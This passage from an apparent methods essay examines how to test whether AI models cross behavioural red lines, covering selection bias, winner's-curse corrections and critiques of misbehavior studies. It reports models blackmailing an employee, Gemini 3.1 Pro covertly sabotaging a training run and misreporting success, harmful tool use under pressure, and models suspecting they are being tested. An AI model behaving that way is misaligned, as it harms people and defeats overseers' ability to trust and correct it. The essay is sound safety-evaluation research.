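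The retest also gives an estimate of the configuration's failure rate. For example, 80 failures in 1,000 new runs put the true rate above about 6.6% with 95% confidence. That is also a lower limit for the worst-case rate. But a retest with few failures can't show that the model respects the red line, because it provides no new evidence about the other 39 configurations.

### Repeated rounds need their own error budget

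If a retest shows no crossing, testers may search again, find another suspicious configuration and retest that one. Each retest is valid on its own, but claiming a crossing if any retest shows one has the same problem as the uncorrected search. If testers do ten rounds and every configuration they retest is exactly on the line, there is a 32% chance that at least one retest will reach 63 failures.

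Testers who plan ten rounds can give each an error level of 0.5%. This raises the threshold from 63 to 70 failures in 1,000 runs and lowers the chance of detecting a configuration that fails 8% of the time from 98% to 89%. If they don't know how many rounds they will need, they can allow 2.5% for the first round, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving the level for each later one. The total never exceeds 5%, but each round requires stronger evidence than the one before.

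A repeat of the same configuration also counts as a round. If a retest shows 62 failures, just below the threshold, and testers run another 1,000 and report whichever result is higher, the reported result is more likely to pass the threshold by chance. Adding runs until the total looks convincing has the same effect, unless the testers planned for this and adjusted the threshold. Once testers use the results of a retest to decide what to do next, those results are part of the search.

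Developers can also misuse repetition to get a pass. A configuration exactly on the line has a 4.3% chance of passing the clearing test, with 38 or fewer failures in 1,000 runs. If a developer reruns the test up to ten times and keeps the best result, that chance rises to 36%. Retesting after changing the model is legitimate, but the result applies only to the new version, and a developer who tries many small changes until one passes is also selecting for lucky results.

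### Correcting the original results

Fresh runs may be impossible because the developer has withdrawn the model version or because outside reviewers have only the published counts. Several statistical methods can correct the winner's result without new data, but they don't all estimate the same quantity.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections for estimating two quantities, the selected option's true value and the best option's true value. In its simulations of business experiments, no method was best for every purpose. The uncorrected result did best when the options were very different, and a method that repeatedly splits the data did best when they were similar. So a tester who wants the misbehavior rate of the configuration they selected may need a different correction from one who wants the highest rate among all the configurations tried.

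*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) shows how to estimate the true value of the option that measured highest. Because the winner's measured value had to be higher than the runner-up's, the paper's conditional method treats that value as a draw from a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's value cut off. The method's interval contains the true values that would make the observed result unsurprising.

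Suppose the highest measured rate is 7% and the next is 6%, with 100 runs per configuration. The standard error of the highest rate is about 2.55 percentage points. The conditional estimate is about 3.2%, the true rate at which half of all results above 6% would also be above 7%. Its 90% interval runs from zero to about 10%, so it hardly narrows down whether the configuration crosses the line. If the highest rate were far above the others, the interval would be close to the ordinary one.

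Close competitors are common when 40 configurations all have low rates. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that conditional intervals of this kind are infinitely wide on average. The method also assumes that exact ties practically never happen, but they are common in counts of a few failures out of 100.

To limit the width, Andrews and colleagues propose hybrid intervals. They first use a small part of the allowed error rate to build intervals that cover the true values of all the options at once. They then apply the conditional method, assuming that the winner's true value lies inside its first interval. The result can't be much wider than that first interval, even in a near tie. However, Berman and colleagues found the hybrid intervals overly cautious in their simulations. The conditional and hybrid methods also both assume normally distributed errors of known size, which is a poor fit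 for data such as two failures in 100 runs.

The hybrid method guarantees coverage only on average over all the options that might have won. Whether that is enough depends on the use. Neufeld and colleagues simulated an experiment with one truly better option and used Bonferroni intervals meant to cover the winner's true value at least 90% of the time. The intervals covered it 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong option won. Neufeld and colleagues object that this shortfall makes researchers overconfident exactly when they have picked the wrong option.

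Average coverage seems sufficient to support a claim that a red line is crossed, because it limits how often testers raise a false alarm, whichever configuration caused it. Engineers have a better reason to want a stronger guarantee than average coverage if they need to know how often the configuration the search selected fails.

The zoom correction, from Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), corrects mainly for configurations whose measured rates are close to the highest. A Bonferroni interval allows for all 40 configurations, even those with no real chance of having the highest true rate. The zoom correction makes little allowance for configurations far below the top one, so its interval narrows as the gap between the top configuration and the rest grows. It can also handle results that are correlated in unknown ways.

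For red lines, this method's most useful property is that its interval covers both the true rate of the configuration found and the highest true rate among those tested. The conditional and hybrid intervals are designed only for the first of these rates.

But the zoom correction would rarely help in a search with 100 runs per configuration. In the version that works for any correlation, the lower end of the interval is the same as Bonferroni's unless the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is more than four times the Bonferroni margin. With a standard error of 1.4 points and 40 configurations, that margin is about 4.5 points, so the gap must exceed 18 points. If the highest measured rate is 7%, the gap can be at most 7 points. With 1,000 runs per configuration, the required gap falls to about 5.7 points, and the method starts to help if one configuration is near 8% and the rest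 are near 2%.

*Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two statisticians, uses part of the allowed error probability to rule out implausible winners and the rest to correct for those that remain. The zoom correction doesn't need this split, and when the winner is far ahead, it gives an interval closer to the ordinary, uncorrected one.

In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) draw the winner at random instead of always taking the highest result, with much higher probabilities for options with higher results. Because they know these probabilities exactly, they can correct for the selection without working out every way an option could have won.

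The user limits how much worse the selected option's result may be than the top result, on average, as a multiple of the spread among the results. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, a limit of 0.1 allows an average loss of 0.14 points, which is small compared with the noise. In one simulated example, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as the new method's. Splitting the data in half gave intervals about as long as the new method's but selected worse options.

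This method gives the stronger, conditional guarantee for the selected option and applies to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a run misbehaves. When the data aren't normally distributed, the guarantee is only approximate and relies on large samples. Testers who have already reported the highest rate from a search also can't properly apply the method to that search unless they select again at random. Testers who can do new runs need the method less, because a fresh retest doesn't take data away from the search.

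### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues developed SIREN for the related problem of reporting how well a model performs after a tool has searched for a good prompt. Once the search has finished and produced a fixed shortlist, SIREN scores every prompt on the shortlist using a separate pool of questions. It repeatedly splits that pool in two, using one half to determine how much weight each prompt gets and the other to measure its performance. The estimate is the weighted average performance, averaged over the splits (ten in the main experiments). SIREN calculates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions, without repeating the search.

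The weights come from a softmax function, which gives more weight to higher-scoring options but never gives all of it to the top-scoring one. This smooth weighting makes the uncertainty easier to estimate. In a simulation with nearly tied options, intervals based on always picking the top-scoring option covered the true value 89.8% of the time, while intervals based on softmax weighting covered it 93.7% to 96.0% of the time.

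The main experiments covered 176 combinations of subject, search tool, model and search budget. The researchers checked whether each method correctly showed if the tuned prompts beat the default one. SIREN was correct in 167 cases, and the highest measured score was correct in 109.

That comparison makes SIREN look better at removing selection bias than it is, because every method was measured against SIREN's own target, the performance of the soft weighting rule. In a further analysis, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data. The average errors were 0.24 percentage points for SIREN and 0.22 for the highest score, and both got the direction right in 165 cases. Much of the original difference came from measuring different quantities.

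The choice of which quantity to estimate matters even more for a red line. SIREN's default softmax weights each option by *e* raised to its score, with scores between 0 and 1, so an 8% misbehavior rate gets only about 6% more weight than a 2% rate. With one configuration at 8% and 39 at 2%, SIREN's estimate would be about 2.2%, close to the plain average and well below the line. Testers could change a setting to concentrate the weight on the highest rates, but this would bring the method closer to always picking the highest-scoring option, which made the intervals less reliable near ties.

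SIREN is therefore a good way to report what users can expect from a tuning procedure, but a poor way to estimate a worst-case rate. Its guarantees also apply only to the frozen shortlist. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search, in which the results keep suggesting new candidates, to future work.

### Configurations nobody tried

None of these methods can reveal the misbehavior rate of an untested configuration. This doesn't matter for a claim that the red line is crossed, but a claim that it is respected covers every reachable configuration, and the 40 tested are usually a tiny fraction of those.

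Suppose the testers drew the 40 configurations at random and measured every true rate perfectly. If all 40 were below the line, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 7.2% of reachable configurations are above it. To bring that share below 0.1%, they would need to draw about 3,000 configurations and find all of them below the line. Even then, an attacker might find an untested configuration above it. To show that every configuration is below the line, the testers would therefore need either to test them all or to show that the rate can differ only by a limited amount between tested and untested ones.

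### Mistakes by the judge

Statistical corrections also don't fix the judge's errors. False alarms made the sea captain prompt's 2% rate look like 7.9%, so a fresh retest with the same judge would wrongly show a crossing about 97% of the time. In the configuration where the judge missed most cases, a 20% rate looked like 2%, so that configuration would nearly always pass the clearing test with 1,000 runs.

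Human checks take much less work for a crossing claim than for a clearing claim. If people read the 80 or so flagged runs in a retest and confirm at least 63 failures, the crossing claim holds, because any failures the judge missed could only add to the count. For a clearing claim, people also have to look for missed failures among the unflagged runs, of which there may be tens of thousands.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a manual check of 100 randomly chosen outputs. Even if such a check finds no mistakes, the judge could still be wrong about 3% of the time, which is a large error when the red line is at 5%. The researchers also recommend checking extra cases near the boundary between a safe answer and a failure to refuse, because their measured failure rates depend heavily on where the judge draws that boundary. The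 extra cases can show which kinds of answer the judge gets wrong, but they deliberately overrepresent hard cases, so testers have to reweight the results before using them to correct a misbehavior rate.

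## What misbehavior tests show when configurations were searched

Researchers who publish misbehavior rates usually want to understand the behavior rather than enforce a red line, and many have to search for a setup that produces it. To compare such a rate with a red line, readers need to know what the researchers varied, how they chose the configuration they report, and whether they ran it again after choosing it. Readers also need to know whether the rate is for one configuration, an average over many, or the share of cases in which at least one of several tries produced the misbehavior. One jailbreak's reported rate of 0.89 was of this last kind and depended on 392 tries per request.

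### A study that had to create the misbehavior it measured

Järviniemi and colleagues are unusually open about their search. They preregistered their questions and analysis, and an appendix lists where they departed from the plan, for example by dropping three models that cost too much to run.

Their main question was how far misbehavior depends on strategic features of a situation, meaning those that would matter to a system pursuing its own goals. A threat to replace the AI is strategic, while the calendar date is not. For each run, they drew values for the 12 features at random and independently. They then fitted a logistic regression, in which the odds of misbehavior are

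exp(*b* + *c*₁ + … + *c*₁₂) to 1.

Here *b* sets the baseline for one model in one environment (a scenario with its tools and messages), and each *c* is the effect of one feature. Raising a *c* by log 2 doubles the odds, which raises a rate from 5% to about 10%, or from 33% to 50%.

Strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of what the regression explained, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%. UK AISI's own summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, reports an effect of roughly a factor of 1.5 each for giving the AI a goal and for a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it. For the more capable half of the models, both effects shrank greatly when the researchers excluded four environments where the behavior often had an innocent explanation.

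All of these results come from environments that the researchers changed until misbehavior appeared. Sometimes a couple of changes were enough. In other cases they tried around a dozen, or rewrote large parts of the environment.

### Circular analysis

Changing a test until it produces a behavior, then using the same test to explain that behavior, can lead to what Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. In their example, researchers build a scenario in which the AI faces discontinuation, and see no misbehavior. They modify the scenario until some appears, then remove only the threat and see less misbehavior. This drop doesn't show that the model has a general tendency toward self-preservation, because the rate would probably have fallen anyway.

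The reason is regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly due to luck, or to details that happened to favor it, so the next result tends to be closer to average. Suppose the threat has no effect, and researchers try 40 versions of the scenario that all include it. As with the 40 equally safe configurations, the highest measured rate will average 5.5% although every true rate is 2%. If they remove the threat from the version with the highest rate and run it again, they will get about 2%. They would also have gotten about 2% by rerunning it with the threat, so the threat only appears to have more than doubled the misbehavior.

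Retesting both versions would reveal that mistake but not a related one. The threat may increase misbehavior under some wordings and reduce it under others, with no effect on average. Researchers who tune the wording only on versions with the threat are likely to end up with one under which the threat increases misbehavior. For that wording, the true rates might be 8% with the threat and 2% without. Ten thousand new runs of each version would confirm the gap, but they wouldn't show that threats generally make the model misbehave.

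Järviniemi and colleagues used two safeguards. They tested each change to an environment on randomly drawn combinations of features instead of the one they expected to produce the most misbehavior. They aimed to raise the average misbehavior rate across combinations, so a change that raised it only alongside a threat counted for less. They also drew the models for these tests at random, to avoid tuning an environment to one model's weaknesses and then comparing that model with the others.

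The first safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the draws favored features that the researchers expected to increase misbehavior. They included a goal conflict 75% of the time, a threat of replacement 50% of the time, and instructions to avoid misaligned or unwanted actions only 15% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this could bias the estimates for the rarer values downward, because those values had less influence on the tuning, but they don't consider it a major limitation.

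The researchers are less confident that the results apply outside the study. The safeguards help ensure that the test measures what it is supposed to measure (construct validity), but not that the results carry over to natural settings (ecological validity), because the researchers still optimized the environments to bring out misbehavior. The models may also have detected this. In 30% of the transcripts that the researchers scanned for such suspicion, Claude Opus 4.5 suspected a test or at least considered the possibility.

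### What the published rates can support

Across all models and environments, the judge classified 132,669 of 628,653 runs (21%) as misbehavior. The researchers ran some pairs of model and environment far more often than others to reduce their uncertainty, so the 21% isn't a plain average over the study's environments. It also isn't an estimate of how often models misbehave in use.

Opus 4.5, for example, misbehaved in 6.4% of its 8,307 runs. All of the misbehavior came from two of the 11 environments, which accounted for two-thirds of the runs. If every environment counts equally, the rate is 1.8%. So the model can be above or below a 5% line depending on how the environments are weighted. For their own analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues reweighted the data so that each model counted equally and variations of one scenario counted for less.

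The mix of features within an environment also affects the average misbehavior rate. In one of those two environments, the user asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as misbehavior. Opus 4.5 failed to send it in 14% of 2,420 runs, but almost never when there was no goal conflict. Three-quarters of the runs included a conflict, so the failure rate in those runs must have been about 19%. If only a quarter had included one, the average would have been about 4.7%, just below the line. The researchers say that no mix of features is the canonical one.

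An average misbehavior rate can still support a claim that a red line was crossed, because the highest rate in a set is never below the average. If Opus 4.5 failed to send the email in 14% of runs on average, at least one combination of features must have a true rate at least that high. With 2,420 runs, the standard error is only 0.7 percentage points, and picking the worst of 11 environments can't have inflated the figure by much. A red line is then crossed if such a combination is reachable and the line covers this behavior. It is doubtful that the line covers it, because the recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification before going ahead, which is a mild way to disobey.

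The same difficulty is more extreme for the pair with the highest misbehavior rate. Llama 3.3 70B misbehaved in 7,107 of 7,118 runs (99.8%) of an environment in which the AI reviews test transcripts from copies of itself and should halt their deployment if they cheated. Sampling noise is negligible at that rate, but many models often failed to read all the transcripts, so a recommendation to deploy may reflect carelessness rather than a cover-up. A red line on concealment would need a definition that distinguishes the two.

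The study does not estimate the worst-case rate over combinations of features. The researchers repeated only a random subset of configurations 30 times each, for a few pairs of model and environment, to find out how much of the behavior is predictable. The regression could suggest which combinations to try first in a search. For instance, if a model misbehaves 5% of the time and two features each multiply the odds by 1.5, the regression predicts a rate of about 11% when both are present, assuming the features don't interact. Even a fuller regression, which included features specific to each environment, captured on average only about half of the predictable variation, so a combination with a high predicted rate would still need to be tested directly.

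### Planned comparisons in PropensityBench

Sehwag and colleagues planned their comparisons in advance instead of searching for the worst setup. They combined 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, financial losses and threats to the AI's continued operation, to create 5,874 tasks. Each task applies the pressure in 12 messages of rising intensity, which don't adapt to what the model does. Human reviewers flagged incoherent scenarios for removal. This filter shouldn't favor scenarios with more misbehavior.

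OpenAI's o3, now an old model, used the harmful tool in 2.2% of cases without pressure, 10.5% with pressure, and 40.3% when the tool also had a harmless-sounding name. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 points or less, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. The researchers highlight o3 because it had the lowest rate under pressure of the 12 models. Choosing it for that reason could make it look slightly safer than it is, but with so little noise, any such bias should be small.

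However, the misbehavior rate without pressure covers a single round, while the rate with pressure covers up to 13. In both, a case counts as misbehavior if the model uses the harmful tool at any point. Each round lasts up to 12 turns, so the model can have as many as 156 turns under pressure, and the safe tool keeps failing throughout them.

If pressure had no effect and every round had the same independent chance *p* of misuse, the score over 13 rounds would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^13. The table compares this value with the measured scores for four models.

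| Model | One round, no pressure | 13 rounds, if the rate never changed | Up to 13 rounds with pressure | The same, with a harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.5% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 38.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |

For o3, the increase from 2.2% to 10.5% is smaller than repetition alone could produce. Pressure may still account for the increase, because extra rounds add less than the formula predicts if misuse is concentrated in a few scenarios. The two scores aren't enough to determine how much of the increase comes from pressure and how much from having more chances.

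The case is clearer for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose 77.8% is about twice what repetition at a constant rate could produce, even under the most favorable assumption. Something in the later rounds must have raised the rate. Pressure is the obvious candidate, though the growing list of errors from the safe tool may have contributed. Sehwag and colleagues found that misuse often came immediately after a pressure message, which supports their view. But a neutral message asking the model to continue might have had some of the same effect, because any new message restarts a model that had given up.

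The comparison between tool names needs no correction for a search, because the researchers planned both conditions. In each condition, the models faced the same rounds, pressure and explicit warnings about what the tool would do. For o3, the harmless-sounding name nearly quadrupled the misbehavior rate.

The 40.3% figure is an average over tasks in the worse of two naming conditions, with four risk areas weighted equally, so the worst-case rate over these tasks is at least that high if one run means a whole simulation. A red line that limits misuse per turn would need a different calculation. The bound also applies to a red line only if the reachable set includes deployments in which the safe tool never works and the harmful tool is the only way to finish the job. Tools do fail in practice, but they rarely keep failing while increasingly senior managers demand results.

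### The blackmail scenario and its critics

In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, led by Aengus Lynch, models acted as an AI agent at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, an employee stands in the way of the agent's goal, and the agent learns from an email that this employee is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee.

Much of the debate about the study concerns how the researchers developed this scenario. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) note that, according to the study's supplementary materials, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal, put strong pressure on the model, and encouraged blackmail in further ways. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that the study lists such optimizations. Neither group discusses whether the published blackmail rates exclude the runs that guided the changes, so we can't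 tell from their accounts how much selection bias the rates contain.

Tuning the scenario is probably a bigger issue here than noise. If the final scenario leads a model to blackmail someone half of the time, new runs will show about the same rate, however many drafts came before. But that rate applies only to that scenario, and small changes to the scenario can change it a lot. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes a rerun of the scenario on seven smaller models. Ministral 8B chose blackmail 18% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 28%, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B chose it only 3% of the time and three models never did. Adding three lines to the system prompt that permitted the model to use personal information to achieve its goals raised Ministral's rate to 68% and Gemma's to 61%.

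Summerfield and colleagues, who are also at the UK AI Security Institute, compare this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were impressed when Washoe, a chimpanzee, saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly cued the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar danger in scenarios that researchers adjust until a model does something alarming.

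They also object that many studies lack a control condition and show only that models sometimes behave imperfectly, which random variation alone would produce. They suggest checking whether an alarming result also appears with a harmless story. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may just be handling contradictory instructions, as it would if told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better.

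This objection matters less for a red line than for a theory of why models misbehave. A red line sets a limit on the misbehavior rate, and a model that exceeds the limit has crossed the line whatever the cause. Testers need a control condition only if they also want to claim that the threat, the goal or the pressure caused the behavior.

The criticism that misbehavior studies use loose definitions applies fully to red lines. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. But an unexpected move may just be a bad one, so a search for the configuration with the most "hacks" could easily return the one in which the model plays worst.

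Defenders of the blackmail study answer that it was a stress test meant to show that safety training can fail in this way, and that a contrived scenario is enough for that purpose. This defense is reasonable, but it limits how others can use the numbers. Summerfield and colleagues quote a similar caveat from a study in which a model concealed insider trading. That study's researchers treated the result as an existence proof and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behavior is in practice. An existence proof is enough for a red line set at zero, but for a line at 5%, testers need a rate and a reason to think that someone could bring about the configuration.

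### Searching first and counting afterward

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, more clearly separates searching for failures from measuring how often they occur. The researchers first explored many simulated deployments with Petri, a tool in which one AI plays out a scenario to test another, and picked out compelling failures from the transcripts. Then they fixed each scenario and collected 20 runs per model, with GPT-5.5 as the judge and a 95% interval for every rate.

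In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on welfare grounds, but the project lead has overruled it. In the featured transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the training run would have no real effect, reported success, and admitted the change only when someone asked directly. Over 20 runs, Gemini interfered without permission 19 times, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly, although most sometimes blocked or altered the experiment openly.

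It's unclear from the description of the counting whether the 20 runs exclude those that led the researchers to choose the scenario, but this hardly matters for Gemini's result. A model with a true rate of 5% would show 11 or more covert cases in about one of every two billion sets of 20 runs. Even if the researchers had tested a million scenarios with 20 runs each, all with true rates of 5%, the chance of seeing such a result in any of them would be about 0.05%. If the judge is right and the scenario is reachable, Gemini 3.1 Pro crosses a 5% line on covert sabotage, and selection bias can't explain the result.

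Kimi's result is much less informative. One case in 20 is exactly 5%, but the 95% interval is about 1% to 24%, and that one case could be a lucky run carried over from the search. A red-line test would need far more runs, all of them new.

The low rates are harder to interpret than the high ones. Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean they didn't find the version of the scenario most likely to make it fail. A model with a true rate of 5% also has a 36% chance of showing no covert sabotage in 20 runs. The results therefore don't show that the ten models with no cases are below the line in this scenario, let alone in one tuned to them.

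Rates from such a search also cannot be averaged to estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the researchers selected scenarios that produced failures. That estimate requires a sample of real use, such as the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI's researchers replayed with new models. The model must also behave in the test as it would elsewhere. In 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs, its output mentioned that the scenario might be an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. This difference is too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

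## Whether a red line should rest on the worst case

A rate from a scenario that researchers searched for reveals little about ordinary use, so whoever writes a red line has to decide whether such rates should count at all. The case for counting them, and for setting the limit on the highest one, has four steps:

1. A red line marks something that must not happen, whatever the circumstances.
2. When very many people use a system, somebody will reach the configurations that are reachable.
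3. An average over configurations can stay low even if the model misbehaves constantly in one of them.
4. The line should therefore limit the worst-case rate, not the average.

This four-step form is a reconstruction. Advocates of red lines usually argue for one or two of the steps and assume the rest.

### Support for the argument

The clearest statement of the worst-case view is *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site about the Global Call. It argues that an AI system should never cross a behavioral red line "even if explicitly instructed to do so", and that developers must ensure robust behavior "for essentially all human inputs". It says statistical error bounds are insufficient because people find jailbreaks by searching for them. The World Economic Forum piece likewise calls for red lines to apply consistently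 "across contexts, geographies and times".

No test could confirm a rate of zero, so the first step supports a low limit on the worst-case rate, but it doesn't determine how low that limit should be.

The claim that somebody will reach every reachable configuration depends on scale. In *Agentic misalignment*, its account of its blackmail study, Anthropic calls the exact scenarios unlikely but possible, and expects the risk of similar ones to grow as companies deploy AI more widely. But scale doesn't guarantee that every configuration will turn up. At a billion runs a day, one that arises by chance once in a trillion runs would appear about once every three years, and one that takes deliberate searching would appear only if somebody searched for it. The claim is plausible only if "reachable" means reachable with a realistic amount of effort.

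An incident from 2026 suggests how a harmful configuration can arise without anyone searching for one. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is a software maintainer's account of an agent that wrote a 1,100-word attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator later published the file that defined its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down, but also not to be an asshole. It contained no jailbreak and no instruction to harm anyone. The maintainer estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

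*The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives a different reason to expect the worst case. It argues that highly capable systems with misaligned goals would seek out edge cases themselves, making every deployment a worst-case scenario. This may be true of such systems, but testers are trying to find out, among other things, whether a given model is one of them.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that excellent average performance can conceal rare but severe failures. Jones and colleagues write that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to produce the behavior. An average gives those queries very little weight.

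### Manipulation or tendency

David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks the blackmail study shows very little. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said that the researchers revised the prompt more than 200 times to get the result, that blackmail was "really the only logical result" in the scenario, and that the model was following instructions rather than scheming.

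He is right about the effort. The online discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes Aengus Lynch, who led the study, describing hundreds of prompt iterations. The researchers also closed off the harmless options. In the scenario, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, the chief executive was out of reach, and the likely successors shared the executive's views. But Anthropic reports that no prompt told a model to blackmail anyone.

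Järviniemi and colleagues make this objection more carefully, warning that a crafted setup may exploit weak robustness to manipulation rather than reveal a general tendency. A result from Kaur supports them by showing that a test's value as evidence depends on how well it discriminates between two hypotheses, not on how often the attack succeeds. Suppose a setup makes 95% of trustworthy models and 99% of untrustworthy ones misbehave. Seeing a model misbehave then multiplies the odds that it is untrustworthy by only 1.04. If the figures were 2% and 60%, the odds would be multiplied by 30.

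The best reply is that a red line limits conduct whatever its cause. An employee blackmailed by an AI agent is no better off if the cause was poor robustness. The OECD post explicitly includes resistance to jailbreaks among the requirements of a behavioral red line.

The distinction between capability and propensity still matters for deciding which configurations belong in the reachable set. For Summerfield and colleagues, a model that performs an act only when told to shows a capability, not a propensity, so ordering an AI to copy itself doesn't test its propensity to do so. Under the OECD post's definition, however, a model that obeys the order crosses the line. Configurations in which the AI is ordered to misbehave should therefore be included if the red line is meant to prevent the harm, but not if it covers propensity alone.

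The cause of the misbehavior also affects what to expect in configurations that nobody has tested. A general tendency toward self-preservation would lead to misbehavior in those too, including ordinary ones, whereas weak robustness mainly means that a skilled person can produce the misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown. It may have little drive to preserve itself, or it may just be reluctant to disturb processes that humans have set up. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown.

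The evidence is mixed on which explanation is right. Lynch was shocked that prompts developed on Claude also produced blackmail in every other frontier model. In the main text-based test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%, but Qwen3-235B did so in only 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers added to the prompt, which raised its rate to 12%. These results make it unlikely that the prompts exploited a quirk of one model. But models with similar training could share a weakness to manipulation, which could also explain why the prompts worked on other models.

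Järviniemi and colleagues have better evidence of a general tendency. Giving the AI a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, increased misbehavior in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. They take this consistency across models and environments as a sign of a general propensity.

Testers can also separately measure a model's starting tendency and how easily it changes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six model families to show more or less of a propensity and measured how far each one moved. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a LessWrong post, suggests timing how long people need to draw out a behavior. Two hundred prompt revisions would then be a measure of the effort required rather than a reason to dismiss the result.

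### Rare configurations and common ones

A high misbehavior rate in a configuration that almost nobody uses may do less harm than a low rate in a common one. Expected harm per day is the number of daily runs times the misbehavior rate times the severity of each failure, summed over all configurations.

Suppose a model runs a million times a day in a common configuration, where it misbehaves 1% of the time, and 100 times a day in a rare one, where it misbehaves 40% of the time. Let a failure in the common configuration have a severity of 1.

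| Case | Runs per day in the rare configuration | Severity of each failure there | Daily harm, common configuration | Daily harm, rare configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal severity | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 40 |
| Rare failures are more severe | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| The rare configuration spreads | 50,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The model fails a 5% limit on the worst-case rate in all three cases, each time because of the rare configuration. If failures in both configurations are equally severe, this is the wrong priority, because the common configuration does 250 times as much harm. The rare configuration does more harm only if its failures are more than 250 times as severe, or if its use grows beyond 25,000 runs a day.

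Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, make a similar point about deliberate misuse. They separate whether a system can help with a harmful act, how well it does so, and whether people actually use it that way. For actual use, they consider frequency, because one terrorist who asks a model about chemical weapons once poses a very different risk from dozens of groups that ask routinely. Sacks also appeals to actual use, saying that a year after the blackmail study nobody had seen such behavior "in the wild". The agent that attacked the software maintainer is a possible counterexample, though it published an insulting post rather than blackmailing him. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic itself described another of the study's tests, in which models could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert, as "extremely contrived".

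Defenders of a worst-case limit can answer that exposure is hard to measure and can change quickly. In the table, one popular post containing the rare configuration's prompt could raise its failures from 40 a day to 20,000 without any change to the model. The average misbehavior rate would rise only from 1.0% to 2.9%, so the model would still meet a 5% limit on the average. Data on actual use also arrive after release, and Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that misusers try to stay hidden. Use is also hard to predict. They recount that US analysts in the 1980s feared public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid detection.

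Severity also supports the worst-case view, because red lines are supposed to cover only severe harms. For a behavior such as helping to build a bioweapon, a severity ratio of 250 or more is easy to imagine.

The objection does show that a worst-case limit isn't enough. A model that misbehaved 1% of the time in every configuration would stay within the 5% limit and still fail 10,000 times a day. Jones and colleagues' behavior frequency, the share of queries whose chance of producing the behavior exceeds a threshold, partly accounts for exposure. With a threshold of 5%, it would rise from 0.01% to 4.8% as the rare configuration spread, but it would not count any failures in the common one. A separate limit on total expected harm would cover those. That limit is probably the better main criterion for mild misbehavior whose harm simply adds up, but the worst-case rate is better where one determined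 person could do great damage.

### A line that every model crosses

If the reachable set includes every prompt, practically every model fails a worst-case limit, as the theorem on unrestricted prompts implies. All models might fail with a narrower set too, as the OECD post acknowledges. The post says that the developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will not cross a given line, and that a full analysis, if one were possible, would probably show that the systems do cross it.

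The post replies that the required level of safety depends on what humanity needs to protect itself, not on what developers can achieve. Nuclear operators must prove that failure is extraordinarily unlikely before they start a plant, even if they don't yet know how to build one that safe.

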